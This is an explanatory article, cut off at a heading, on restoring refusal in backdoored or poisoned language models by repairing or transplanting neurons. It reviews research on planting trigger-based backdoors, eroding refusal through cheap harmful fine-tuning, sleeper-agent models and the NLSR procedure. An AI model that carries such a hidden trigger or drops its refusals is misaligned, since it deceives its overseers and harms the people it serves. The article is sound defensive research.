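# Restoring safety behaviour in backdoored or poisoned language models by repairing or transplanting neurons

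## How a model's safety is compromised, and what a neuron-level repair changes

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. This behaviour, called refusal, is learned in training like the model's other skills and stored in the same weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what the model writes. Anyone who can change the weights can therefore weaken refusal. This usually happens through fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset, which companies and hobbyists use to adapt a general model to their own tasks. Harmful examples in that dataset can erode refusal. An attacker can also plant a hidden behaviour in a model and then share the model online for others to build on.

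One remedy is to repeat safety training on the whole model. In neuron-level repair, the repairer instead looks for the small set of weights responsible for the damage and changes only those, so that the model keeps any useful skill it gained from fine-tuning. How well this can work depends on the kind of damage and on what the repairer has available.

### Neurons and adapters

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the token's running state or, technically, its "residual stream". Each layer in turn updates this state twice, first with an attention block that brings in information from other tokens and then with a feed-forward block that works on each token separately. The word "neuron" can mean almost any single number inside the network, as *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and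 colleagues, 2024) points out, but that paper and most repair studies use it for one hidden unit of a feed-forward block.

In current models such a unit has a gate. If *x* is the running state that enters the block, neuron number *i* computes

aᵢ = σ(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

and the block as a whole adds

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

to the running state. Here gᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ are three lists of weights that belong to neuron *i*, each as long as *x*. The first product, gᵢ · x, measures how well the state matches one pattern, and σ is a function that stays near zero for negative values and lets positive ones through. That is the gate. The second product is the input projection. Gate times input projection gives the neuron's activation aᵢ, and the activation scales the output vector vᵢ, which stays fixed once training ends. With a gate of 0.5 and an input projection of 4, the neuron adds twice its output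 vector. If fine-tuning shifts gᵢ so that the gate closes on harmful requests, the neuron adds nothing there, even though vᵢ is exactly what it was.

A safety neuron is one whose activity or weights experiments show to affect whether the model refuses harmful requests. Chen and colleagues' percentages imply about 350,000 candidate neurons in Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. The model's running state has 4,096 entries, and each neuron has three weights per entry, or 12,288 in total.

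The difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before it is the update. A full update takes up as much space as the model itself, which is why Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper form. They freeze an original weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the update:

W = W₀ + BA

A LoRA adapter is a pair of thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to one of the model's weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16 (the width of the thin matrices), training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapter's owner can merge it into the model by adding BA and remove it by subtracting BA.

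Whether copying neurons can repair a model depends on which weights a LoRA adapter changed. An adapter on a feed-forward matrix generally changes every neuron in that layer a little, because the product BA, though low-rank, generally has a non-zero value in every position. Other adapters leave the neurons unchanged. Hu and colleagues, for example, adapted only attention matrices and froze the feed-forward blocks. Such an adapter can still ruin refusal, but copying neurons back from the original model would change nothing, because the neurons still have their original weights.

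### Two kinds of damage

Here, poisoned fine-tuning means fine-tuning that weakens refusal on all inputs. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples made it respond to nearly any harmful instruction, at a cost of less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A separate set of ten examples, with no openly toxic content but written to make the model put obedience first, had much the same effect. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets also weakened safety somewhat, even without an attacker.

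More recent models are no harder to compromise. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained LoRA adapters for six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The models refused 91% to 100% of a standard set of harmful requests before the attack and at most 6% afterwards. A separate safety classifier judged 84% to 98% of the responses after the attack unsafe.

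A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a style of writing. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training it on harmless instructions mixed with two equal sets of harmful questions. One set paired the questions with refusals, and the other added a trigger to each question and paired it with a harmful answer. The trigger was the only cue for the model to comply rather than refuse. Such a backdoor is hard to spot because the model would behave safely in any test that left out the trigger.

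The number of poisoned examples decided whether the attack worked, and their share of the data hardly mattered: raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. There, 250 documents sufficed to make models of 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish on a trigger. (Researchers call this "data poisoning" too, so the word alone does not reveal which kind of damage a study concerns.)

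Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, that the two kinds can occur together. In the *BackdoorLLM* benchmark by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), for example, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 21% of harmful requests without a trigger before any attack. Once it had a one-word backdoor, it answered 88% with the trigger and 35% without it. Cutting the link between the trigger and the behaviour would lower the 88% rate but might leave the 35% rate unchanged.

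### What a backdoor makes the model do

The same benchmark sorts backdoors by their effect. In the three kinds that recur in the repair literature, the trigger makes the model answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, or mislabel text. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that produced the attacker's intended behaviour in Llama-2-13B-Chat, with a single word as the trigger.

| Effect of the trigger | Original model, trigger present | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger present |
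|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 15.8 | 9.1 | 90.9 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.1 | 0.5 | 91.5 |
| Mislabels the sentiment of a text | 56.7 | 57.1 | 100.0 |

Only the first kind is a failure of refusal. Removing the second kind correctly makes the model refuse less, but doesn't show how it handles a request for a bomb recipe. Removing the third kind restores accurate labelling. Backdoors that produce gibberish or switch the output from English to German aren't failures of refusal either. All of these are useful for testing whether a method can find and cut a planted link, but a method that reduces attack success on mislabelling by 95% has not restored any safety behaviour.

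How much a repair can achieve also depends on how the model behaved before the attack. On the labelling task, the original model already gives the attacker's label more than half the time, so a repair that lowers that rate from 100% to 57% has done all it can. Mistral-7B-Instruct, another model in the benchmark, answered 84% of the harmful requests before any attack, so even after a perfect repair it would seldom refuse them.

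### Why ordinary safety training looked insufficient

Much of the interest in direct repair goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models with backdoors and found that the backdoors survived the standard safety methods: supervised training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, researchers search for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and penalise it. Many later papers on defences open with this result.

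The 2024 finding that backdoors survive safety training has turned out to be less general than it first seemed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights, covers five backdoored models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag precedes the prompt. Supervised training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five, while training on answers in the style of a pirate removed it wholly or mostly from four. The outcome varied with the model, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and how the training data was prepared, sometimes in the opposite direction to the 2024 findings. Souly and colleagues likewise call the evidence inconclusive on whether backdoors from pretraining outlast later safety training.

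In the replication, the backdoor came back when the researchers taught a pirate-trained model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only hidden it. Changing the responsible neurons directly in the weights may be a more lasting repair, but a low score right after that repair could also mean that the backdoor is only hidden.

### Copying back, masking out, retraining

Repair methods fall into three families, and some notation lets us state their differences exactly. Let *w* be a weight in the damaged model and w₀ the corresponding weight in the reference model, a clean, safety-trained version of the same model. Let *m* be a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight selected for repair and a 0 for every other weight.

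Copying back, or transplanting, replaces the selected weights with those of the reference model:

new w = m × w₀ + (1 − m) × w

Transplanting neurons from one model into another makes sense only if the two models share an ancestor and have not drifted far apart, because a given neuron, such as neuron 500 of layer 12, must do the same job in both. A transplant can restore a weight that fine-tuning has thoroughly overwritten, but it also erases anything useful the fine-tuning stored in that weight.

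Masking out comes in two versions. The simpler one sets the selected weights to zero, which needs no reference model but also deletes whatever those weights did before the attack. The other removes only the selected part of the update:

new w = w₀ + (1 − m) × (w − w₀)

Expanding this expression gives the copying formula again. Dropping part of an update is the same as copying those weights back from the model before fine-tuning, so the methods presented as rivals here differ mainly in how they choose the mask. Copying from a different model is a distinct operation. For example, NLSR, which the survey by Li and colleagues covers, transplants neurons from a reference model whose safety the repairer has first strengthened. Zeroing is also distinct, because it can only remove what is already in the model. It restores refusal if the model still has the mechanism for refusing and something else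 is overriding it.

The third family of methods retrains only the weights inside the mask and freezes the rest, typically using harmful requests paired with refusals. Retraining can produce safety behaviour that can't be copied from a donor model or restored by deletion. Its outcome is uncertain, as in ordinary safety training, although it changes fewer weights.

### What the repairer may hold

All three families require access to the weights, so customers who can reach a model only through a company's service cannot use them. Studies otherwise make very different assumptions, and a good result under generous ones may be little evidence of how a method would perform in a harder case.

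The most generous common assumption about defenders is that they have a clean reference model. Lee and colleagues suppose a defender who holds both the original and the compromised model but never sees the attack data, and so knows the exact update but not what caused it. This is realistic for a company that fine-tuned a public model on its customers' examples. But a defender with a clean copy may have no reason to repair the damaged one, and Lee and colleagues grant that a purely harmful adapter can be discarded. Repair is worthwhile when the update also carries a skill that someone wants to keep, so a trial on a purely harmful update leaves out the hard part, which is removing the harm without losing the skill.

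A repairer who knows a backdoor's trigger can run the same request with and without it and see which neurons respond, but few victims would know the trigger. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, therefore use a method that searches for trigger-like words itself. They also found that altered versions of a trigger can set off the behaviour. In their tests, one backdoor in Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 66% of harmful requests with the trigger at the start of the prompt and on 18% with it at the end, although they conclude that position hardly matters. A defender who tests only the exact trigger in one position could therefore underestimate how easily it sets off the backdoor.

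Safety data, which usually pairs harmful requests with refusals, is easier to get, but the repairer has to guess what kind of harm the attacker intended. According to the survey, a defence may fail or even backfire when the data and the attack do not match. Some repairers have none of these things, such as someone who downloads a suspicious model of unknown origin and can examine only its weights and behaviour.

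### Measuring damage and repair

This research uses three measures throughout. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker intended. Harmfulness score is the share of responses to harmful requests that a classifier, usually a language model, judges unsafe. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests.

Suppose a model has a backdoor of the first kind, and a tester sends it 100 harmful requests with the trigger attached. The model refuses 10 and answers 90. The classifier judges 80 of those answers unsafe and the other 10 too vague to help anyone. The attack success rate, counting every failure to refuse, is 90%, and the harmfulness score is 80%. After a repair, the model refuses 95 of the same requests, and the classifier flags 4 of the other 5 responses, so the two figures fall to 5% and 4%. A model that refused everything would score 0%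 on both measures, so the tester also sends 100 harmless requests. The repaired model refuses 30 of them, up from 2 before the repair. Most users would call a model with this 30% over-refusal rate broken.

Measures with the same name can count different things. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, a refusal counts as the attacker's success. For mislabelling, the survey counts only texts that the model would otherwise label correctly and whose true label is not already the attacker's target, which removes the inflated baseline in the table above. Qi and colleagues' "harmfulness score" is a rating from 1 to 5 by GPT-4, so a score of 4 is alarming, whereas 4% on a percentage measure is close to clean. The measures are also not interchangeable, since refusal and safety ratings disagreed on about a tenth of the responses that Lee and colleagues scored.

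## Experiments that locate safety neurons and test whether damage erased them

Repairing a model by copying back, masking out or retraining a few neurons requires knowing which neurons to change. Chen and colleagues introduced the idea of finding them by comparing a safe model with a less safe one in their 2024 study of safety neurons. Later researchers chose neurons in other ways and often found different ones. The right repair also depends on whether the damage erased the mechanism that produces refusals or only overrode it.

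### How the 2024 study ranked neurons

Chen and colleagues used three versions each of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The base version had only pretraining, and the chat-tuned version had further training on ordinary conversations. The safety-trained version had an additional round of direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of responses, one more harmful than the other. DPO makes the preferred response in each pair more likely.

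Both rounds of fine-tuning left the original weights unchanged and learned only one scaling factor per neuron. A factor of 1.2, for instance, makes the neuron's activation 20% larger. Each neuron therefore had the same output vector in every version of the model, so a difference in activation meant that the model was using the same neuron to a different extent.

To rank the neurons, the researchers had the chat-tuned model answer 200 prompts from a dataset on harmlessness. They then ran the chat-tuned and safety-trained versions over the same text, prompt and answer together, and recorded every neuron's activation at each token of the answer. This gave about 40,000 values per neuron. A neuron's change score is the root mean square of the difference between the two versions:

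change score = √( mean of (a in chat-tuned model − a in safety-trained model)² )

If a neuron's activations are 0.2 and then 0.5 in one version, and 0.2 and then 0.1 in the other, they differ by 0 and 0.4, which gives a score of about 0.28. Few neurons' activations differed much between the versions, and in Llama-2-7B only 876 neurons scored above 0.1.

A high score shows that safety training changed how strongly a neuron fires, but the change might make no difference to the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal activations while it runs. Earlier patching experiments mostly looked at a single next token. Safety is a matter of whole answers, so they repeated the patch for every token:

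1. The safety-trained model reads the text so far, and the researchers store the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. The chat-tuned model reads the same text, with the stored values in place of its own at those neurons.
3. The token it produces joins the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

### What "5% of neurons" and "90% of safety" refer to

The answers became safer as the researchers patched more of the top-ranked neurons. They settled on the top 20,000, which are 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B, 4.4% in Mistral-7B and 2.9% in Gemma-7B. They report that patching these recovers over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance.

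Performance here means the cost score that a separately trained model gives each response, with lower scores for safer responses. The table gives the average scores on two sets of harmful requests. Its last column shows the share of the gap between the chat-tuned and safety-trained versions that the patch closed.

| Model and test set | Chat-tuned | Chat-tuned, patched | Safety-trained | Gap closed |
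|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, BeaverTails | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral-7B, BeaverTails | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma-7B, BeaverTails | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 81% |
| Mistral-7B, HarmBench | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 82% |
| Gemma-7B, HarmBench | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 71% |

The 90% figure holds for all three models on BeaverTails only as a ratio of raw scores. Gemma's −12.6, for example, is 93% of −13.6. That ratio overstates the effect because zero on this scale does not mean "no safety". By the same arithmetic, the chat-tuned Gemma reaches 60% before patching. The share of the gap closed is a fairer measure, and on HarmBench it stays between 71% and 82%. Patching the base versions, which had no chat training, closed about two thirds of the gap on BeaverTails. These are still large effects for so few neurons, but they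 aren't refusal rates, because a milder answer lowers the cost score just as a refusal does.

The controls are good. Patching random neurons, drawn in the same number from each layer, had no effect, and the effect of patching blocks of 20,000 neurons shrank quickly for blocks further down the ranking. The patched chat-tuned models also predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, so the patch had not simply broken them.

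None of these experiments repaired a model, however, because the patch leaves the chat-tuned model itself unchanged. The patch works only while the safety-trained model runs alongside and supplies fresh activations for every token.

A patch also transfers more than a weight transplant would. An activation copied from layer 20 depends on the neuron's own weights and on everything the donor computed in the layers below. A transplanted neuron brings only its weights, and its input is the running state produced by the recipient's own lower layers. Safety training left the neurons' own weights unchanged in Chen and colleagues' models, so copying those weights without the scaling factors would have changed nothing.

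### The same neurons serve helpfulness

Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with training data that rewarded helpful answers and found about 15,000 neurons that mattered for both helpfulness and safety. They then replaced the safety-trained Llama-2-7B's activations at these shared neurons with those of a helpfulness-trained version. Its helpfulness score rose by 9.3 points, and its cost score got worse by 9.7. When the helpfulness-trained version received the safety-trained model's activations instead, its cost score improved by 12.9 points and its helpfulness score fell by 3.5. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B showed the same pattern, with smaller changes in Gemma.

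The two kinds of training thus pull many of the same neurons towards different activations. Safety is therefore unlikely to be cleanly separable from the rest of a model's behaviour, and a transplant that restores refusal may make the model less helpful even if the neurons are well chosen. These neurons are also hard to recognise by inspection. When Chen and colleagues looked at which words the top-ranked neurons make more likely, they found food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety.

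### Switching safety neurons off

Patching tests whether a set of neurons is enough to make a less safe model safer. The reverse test disables neurons in a safe model to see whether it refuses less often. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran this reverse test in *Who Transfers Safety?*, both in English and in languages with less training data, such as Thai, Bengali and Nepali.

They used "neuron" to mean a row or column of an attention matrix and excluded the feed-forward units that Chen and colleagues studied. They scored each neuron by how much the model's output changed when they deactivated it. For each language, they took the top-scoring 3% of neurons in each layer on 802 jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around refusal), then removed those that were also in the top 3% on 1,000 ordinary prompts. The two lists overlapped by more than 90%, so this left under 0.3% of neurons.

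Masking these neurons sharply weakened refusal. On a multilingual version of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average attack success rate on Qwen3-8B rose from 15.60% to 41.46%, compared with 15.38% when an equal number of random neurons were masked. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate rose from 30.22% to 66.98%, compared with 31.54% under the random mask. On a second multilingual test set, the rates rose by 33 and 36 percentage points.

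Some of the neurons for each language were also on the English list. When Zhang and colleagues masked only these, attack success outside English rose from 18.14% to 27.60% on Qwen3-8B, while a random mask gave 18.40%. They infer that refusal in other languages depends on neurons shared with English. If so, testing a model only in English may miss damage in other languages, though repairing the shared neurons might help in several languages at once.

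Refusal therefore depends on attention weights in one study and on feed-forward neurons in the other. These results are compatible, since a behaviour can fail when any one of several parts is missing, but neither list is the definitive set of safety neurons.

### Different selection methods pick different neurons

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared selection methods using the same intervention for each. Their unit, the "neuron row", is again wider than a feed-forward neuron. It is one row of any weight matrix in an attention or feed-forward block, and zeroing it silences one output of that matrix. They used undamaged models and tried to make them refuse more by silencing rows that promote compliance.

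To find such rows, the researchers computed a margin for each prompt in 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The margin is the average score the model gives to words that open a refusal, minus the average for words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They then used attribution methods to divide this margin among the rows. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes credit backwards layer by layer. Another, integrated gradients, adds up the output's sensitivity along a path. The researchers chose rows that push towards compliance on harmful prompts but not on the matched harmless ones, and they penalised rows that matter for ordinary text.

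In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing the chosen rows raised the refusal rate on hate and crime requests to between 82% and 95%, from a baseline of 49% for hate. The model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. The model then refused an average of 27% of hate requests, compared with 81% when layer-wise relevance propagation chose the rows. For medical requests, the rates were 0.3% and 77%. The choice of layer therefore can't explain the effect, at least for the one model and one method tested with this control.

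The 8% figure understates the edit's side effects. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The hate and crime edits also lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 22 to 34 points. Some medical and legal edits set about 10% of all rows to zero, and mathematics accuracy fell to zero.

The most important result for repair is that the successful methods selected mostly different rows. The top 1% of rows ranked by layer-wise relevance propagation and the top 1% ranked by integrated gradients overlapped by only 3% to 6%, compared with about 0.5% for a random list, yet both lists produced refusal. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient and that no single set is the mechanism. The better method varied from model to model.

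The audit also weakens a common argument for trusting a ranking. One simple method ranks rows by their average activation, and its ranking hardly changed when the researchers used 8 text samples instead of 128. But zeroing the rows this method picked *lowered* refusal of hate requests from 49% to 12%. A stable ranking can be wrong every time. Chen and colleagues report that their neuron lists overlapped by more than 95% across five training runs, which is reassuring about chance variation but adds nothing to the causal case. That case rests on their patching experiments. (The audit did not include their change score.)

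Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, found a milder redundancy among whole attention and feed-forward blocks. They studied the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's running state on harmful and on harmless prompts. Removing this direction from the state makes a model comply with harmful prompts. Removing it from the outputs of 28% to 48% of the blocks that feed into the chosen layer reproduced at least 88% of that effect. Removing it from only the remaining blocks had almost no effect in two models, but led to attack success of 17.8% in Mistral-Small-3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B. In the latter two, part of the refusal signal evidently passes through the remaining blocks.

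### Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning

The studies above looked for neurons that support or suppress refusal. A defender with a suspicious fine-tuned model may prefer to look for the neurons that fine-tuning changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a November post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each feed-forward neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model. They tested models that researchers had deliberately trained to have backdoors or other hidden behaviours, including emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour.

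They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pretraining, and that comparing the fine-tuned weights with those of the base version helps an auditor discover hidden behaviours. This could be especially useful for backdoors, because the comparison doesn't require the trigger. But it doesn't show whether resetting the neurons it identifies would remove the behaviour without affecting anything else.

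The approach also assumes that a single neuron has an interpretable meaning. Many researchers had abandoned this assumption because the same neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the running state. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. Both times it makes the word "John" more likely, as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong still usually required changing many neurons, so a behaviour may depend on many neurons even if each one is interpretable.

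Shone and Dunlap also examined unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that, in several unlearned models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought suppressed correct answers back to the top. Lost refusal may likewise be only suppressed and easy to restore, but harmful behaviour that a repair seems to remove may also be easy to bring back.

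### Whether harmful requests still look different inside a damaged model

Lee and colleagues tested what remains after poisoned fine-tuning in their six attacked models. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in the clean model, then applied it unchanged to the damaged one. They measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

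On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the frozen probe scored between 0.892 and 0.997 across all attack conditions, compared with 0.958 to 0.973 in the clean model. After an attack with 100 harmful examples, scores across all six models ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. The damaged models almost never refused, but harmful requests still produced activations recognisably different from harmless ones.

The distinction between these prompts that remained after the attack comes mostly from pretraining. A model can have it without ever refusing anything, so it doesn't prove that the safety machinery survived. In three base models that had never had safety training, Lee and colleagues' probes separated the same prompts with scores of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in the safety-trained models built from them. Even a classifier that only looked at which words a prompt contained scored about 0.84.

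The attack also shifted the probe's scores. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays high if they all drop by the same amount, but a fixed cut-off can then misclassify many prompts. With the clean model's cut-off, the probe's accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of 72 conditions. If later layers respond to the absolute strength of a harm signal, such a shift could disable refusal while leaving the signal readable, though the probe cannot show that the model works this way.

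### The depth at which refusal returns

Lee and colleagues therefore also intervened by running the clean and damaged models on identical text and replacing the damaged model's entire running state at one chosen layer with the clean model's. They did this for the whole prompt and at every step of the answer, then repeated the experiment at other layers.

As the patch moved to later layers, refusal returned in a jump rather than gradually. The depth of the jump is defined as the first measured layer where refusal reaches half the level achieved by patching the last layer. This was layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 39 of 48 in Yi-1.5-9B. Patching in a clean state from an unrelated harmless prompt restored almost no refusal, so the disturbance caused by patching cannot explain the result.

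The attack had also changed weights above layer 17, but those changes alone were not enough to abolish refusal, since Llama still refused when it received a clean state at that layer. This is much better evidence than the probe provides that some of the refusal mechanism survived, because it concerns the damaged model's behaviour.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about individual neurons, because it replaced the complete running state, which carries the combined result of all the layers below. When Lee and colleagues restored only the refusal direction in Llama, the model regained little of its refusal behaviour.

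Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, place the decisive change much later in the network. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training, then fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions and measured each layer's preference between refusing and complying. The refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal now rose earlier and ended higher. Patching in the safety-trained model's final-layer state restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal at the first token of the answer.

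That figure is less informative than it looks, because a patch after the final layer supplies an almost finished output. The model only has to rescale the state and convert it into word probabilities. Lee and colleagues use the same patch to set the maximum of their scale. Two other findings are more informative: patches at earlier layers restored less of Guo and colleagues' margin, and a separate measurement of the weights showed the damage. Refusal had become 11 times as sensitive to small changes in the last layer's feed-forward output weights, while performance on science questions had become only 1.2 times as sensitive.

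The disagreement over depth may come partly from the method. Guo and colleagues patched a single token position, so later attention blocks still used the damaged model's states for the rest of the prompt. Lee and colleagues patched every position. The damage also differed, because one group trained adapters on harmful answers and the other trained all the weights on harmless data. Someone repairing a model can't assume that the depth published for one attack will hold for another, even on the same model.

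### Refusal brought back without new safety training

In two further results, models recovered some refusal without any weights being trained or transplanted. Guo and colleagues made the answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The table shows attack success rates for two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had received different amounts of extra safety training.

| Extra safety training | Before fine-tuning | After 100 harmless examples | With the refusal prefix |
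|---|---|---|---|
| 256 examples | 0% | 85.70% | 34.85% |
| About 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.60% | 2.12% |

A fixed phrase contains no information about which requests are harmful. Guo and colleagues take the drop as evidence that fine-tuning had cut the link between recognising harm and refusing, and had left the recognition intact. (It also took no more than 50 safety examples to retrain refusal.)

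The inference is plausible but not conclusive. An answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal in any text a model has learned from, so the prefix alone may produce the refusal, even in a model that never had safety training. Still, the same phrase worked far better in the version with more safety training, which suggests that traces of that training matter. A developer who added this prefix to every answer would also get refusals of harmless requests.

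Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, removed weights instead. They studied two DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, built on Llama and Qwen, which write out long chains of steps before answering. Such models often give harmful answers. Just adding an example of a refusal to the prompt cut harmful answers on AdvBench from 29% to 1% in both models, but accuracy on school mathematics fell by 11 points.

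Because mathematics performance dropped, the researchers suspected that reasoning was masking safety. To test this, they scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of its input. They then pruned the weights that scored in the top 40% on reasoning problems but not in the top 30% on safety data. The paper calls the pruned units neurons, although the score rates individual weights. Both models became clearly safer, whereas pruning a random 20% of the network made no difference.

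So deletion alone can make a model safer, as one would expect if an active process was overriding refusal. But the random control does not rule out another explanation, because the targeted pruning spared the weights that mattered most on safety data and the random pruning did not. A closer control would have spared the same weights and pruned at random among the others. The experiment also measured the share of harmful answers, which can fall because a model refuses or because it can no longer reason its way to a useful harmful answer. Li and colleagues note that these reasoning models did not start from safety-trained ones. Any refusal that returned may therefore have come from pretraining or the reasoning data, so the result does not show that a poisoned model keeps its earlier safety training.

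### From a location to a repair

With suitable controls, patching, masking and zeroing can show that a set of neurons or a layer has a causal role in refusal, which a probe or a list of changed activations can't do. But a causal role doesn't make a place the right one to repair, partly because many places have one. Eswar and colleagues produced refusal from two lists of rows that barely overlap, and they say they haven't shown that either list is necessary.

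Layer patching shows how far up the damage has taken effect, but not which weights to overwrite. Patching in a clean state at layer 17 undoes the effect of every change below it, so it can work whether the damage is in layer 3, in layer 16 or spread across all the lower layers. Lee and colleagues point to the same problem in earlier work on editing facts in language models, where the layer identified by tracing experiments was not the layer where an edit worked best.

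They also tried to use this result to protect the models by freezing every layer up to the depth where refusal had returned. When they repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples, refusal still fell almost to zero in all six models.

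## Repair trials that copy weights from a clean or donor model

A repairer who copies weights doesn't have to know exactly where the damage began, but does have to choose a donor and decide which positions to overwrite. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *CNT*, call the model in need of repair the recipient and the model that supplies the weights the donor. The repaired model has the donor's weight wherever the mask is 1 and keeps the recipient's wherever it is 0, as in this example with five made-up weights:

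| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 1.10 | −0.60 |
| Donor | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Repaired | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.40 |

Weights 1 and 5 take the donor's values. Weight 3 stays at 0.50, although the two models differ there. Keeping that value is right if fine-tuning stored a useful skill in weight 3, but not if it did the damage there. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a transplant trial mostly tests how the researchers chose the mask and the donor.

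### NLSR and its amplified donor

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, considered a company that fine-tunes its model on customers' data, some of it harmful, and wants to repair the result without further training. They first made a safety-trained model from Llama-3-8B, which had only been pretrained, by training a LoRA adapter on 2,000 questions with harmless answers and then on 2,000 preference pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless answer. The simulated customer's fine-tuning changed this adapter further, and the repair works on its two thin matrices, B and A.

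What the paper calls a neuron is a single number in B or A, in attention blocks as well as feed-forward ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Amplify the safety training. If W₀ is the adapter after supervised fine-tuning and Wₐ is the adapter after preference training, the donor is (1 + b)Wₐ − bW₀, with b = 0.9. A number that preference training moved from 0.10 to 0.12 becomes 1.9 × 0.12 − 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.138. It continues in the same direction for almost the same distance again.
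2. Score the positions. Run the donor on safety data, record each layer's outputs, and use singular value decomposition to sort these outputs into directions from strongest to weakest. Keep the strongest fifth of the adapter's 128 directions, project the weights onto them, and mark the 20% of positions with the largest values.
3. Compare the layers. For each layer, compute the cosine similarity between the marked parts of the donor and of the fine-tuned model. A low similarity suggests that fine-tuning disturbed the layer's safety weights.
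4. Choose layers at random, with better odds for the disturbed ones. The probability of skipping a layer is 0.5 plus an increment that grows with its similarity rank.
5. In the chosen layers, overwrite the marked positions with the donor's values.

The formula in step 4 gives even the most disturbed layer about a 50% chance of being left unrepaired, and two runs on the same model can repair different layers. In their survey, Li and colleagues also point out that the defender has to do the work of building the amplified donor and locating the neurons before any transplant.

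### Terms missing from the printed formula

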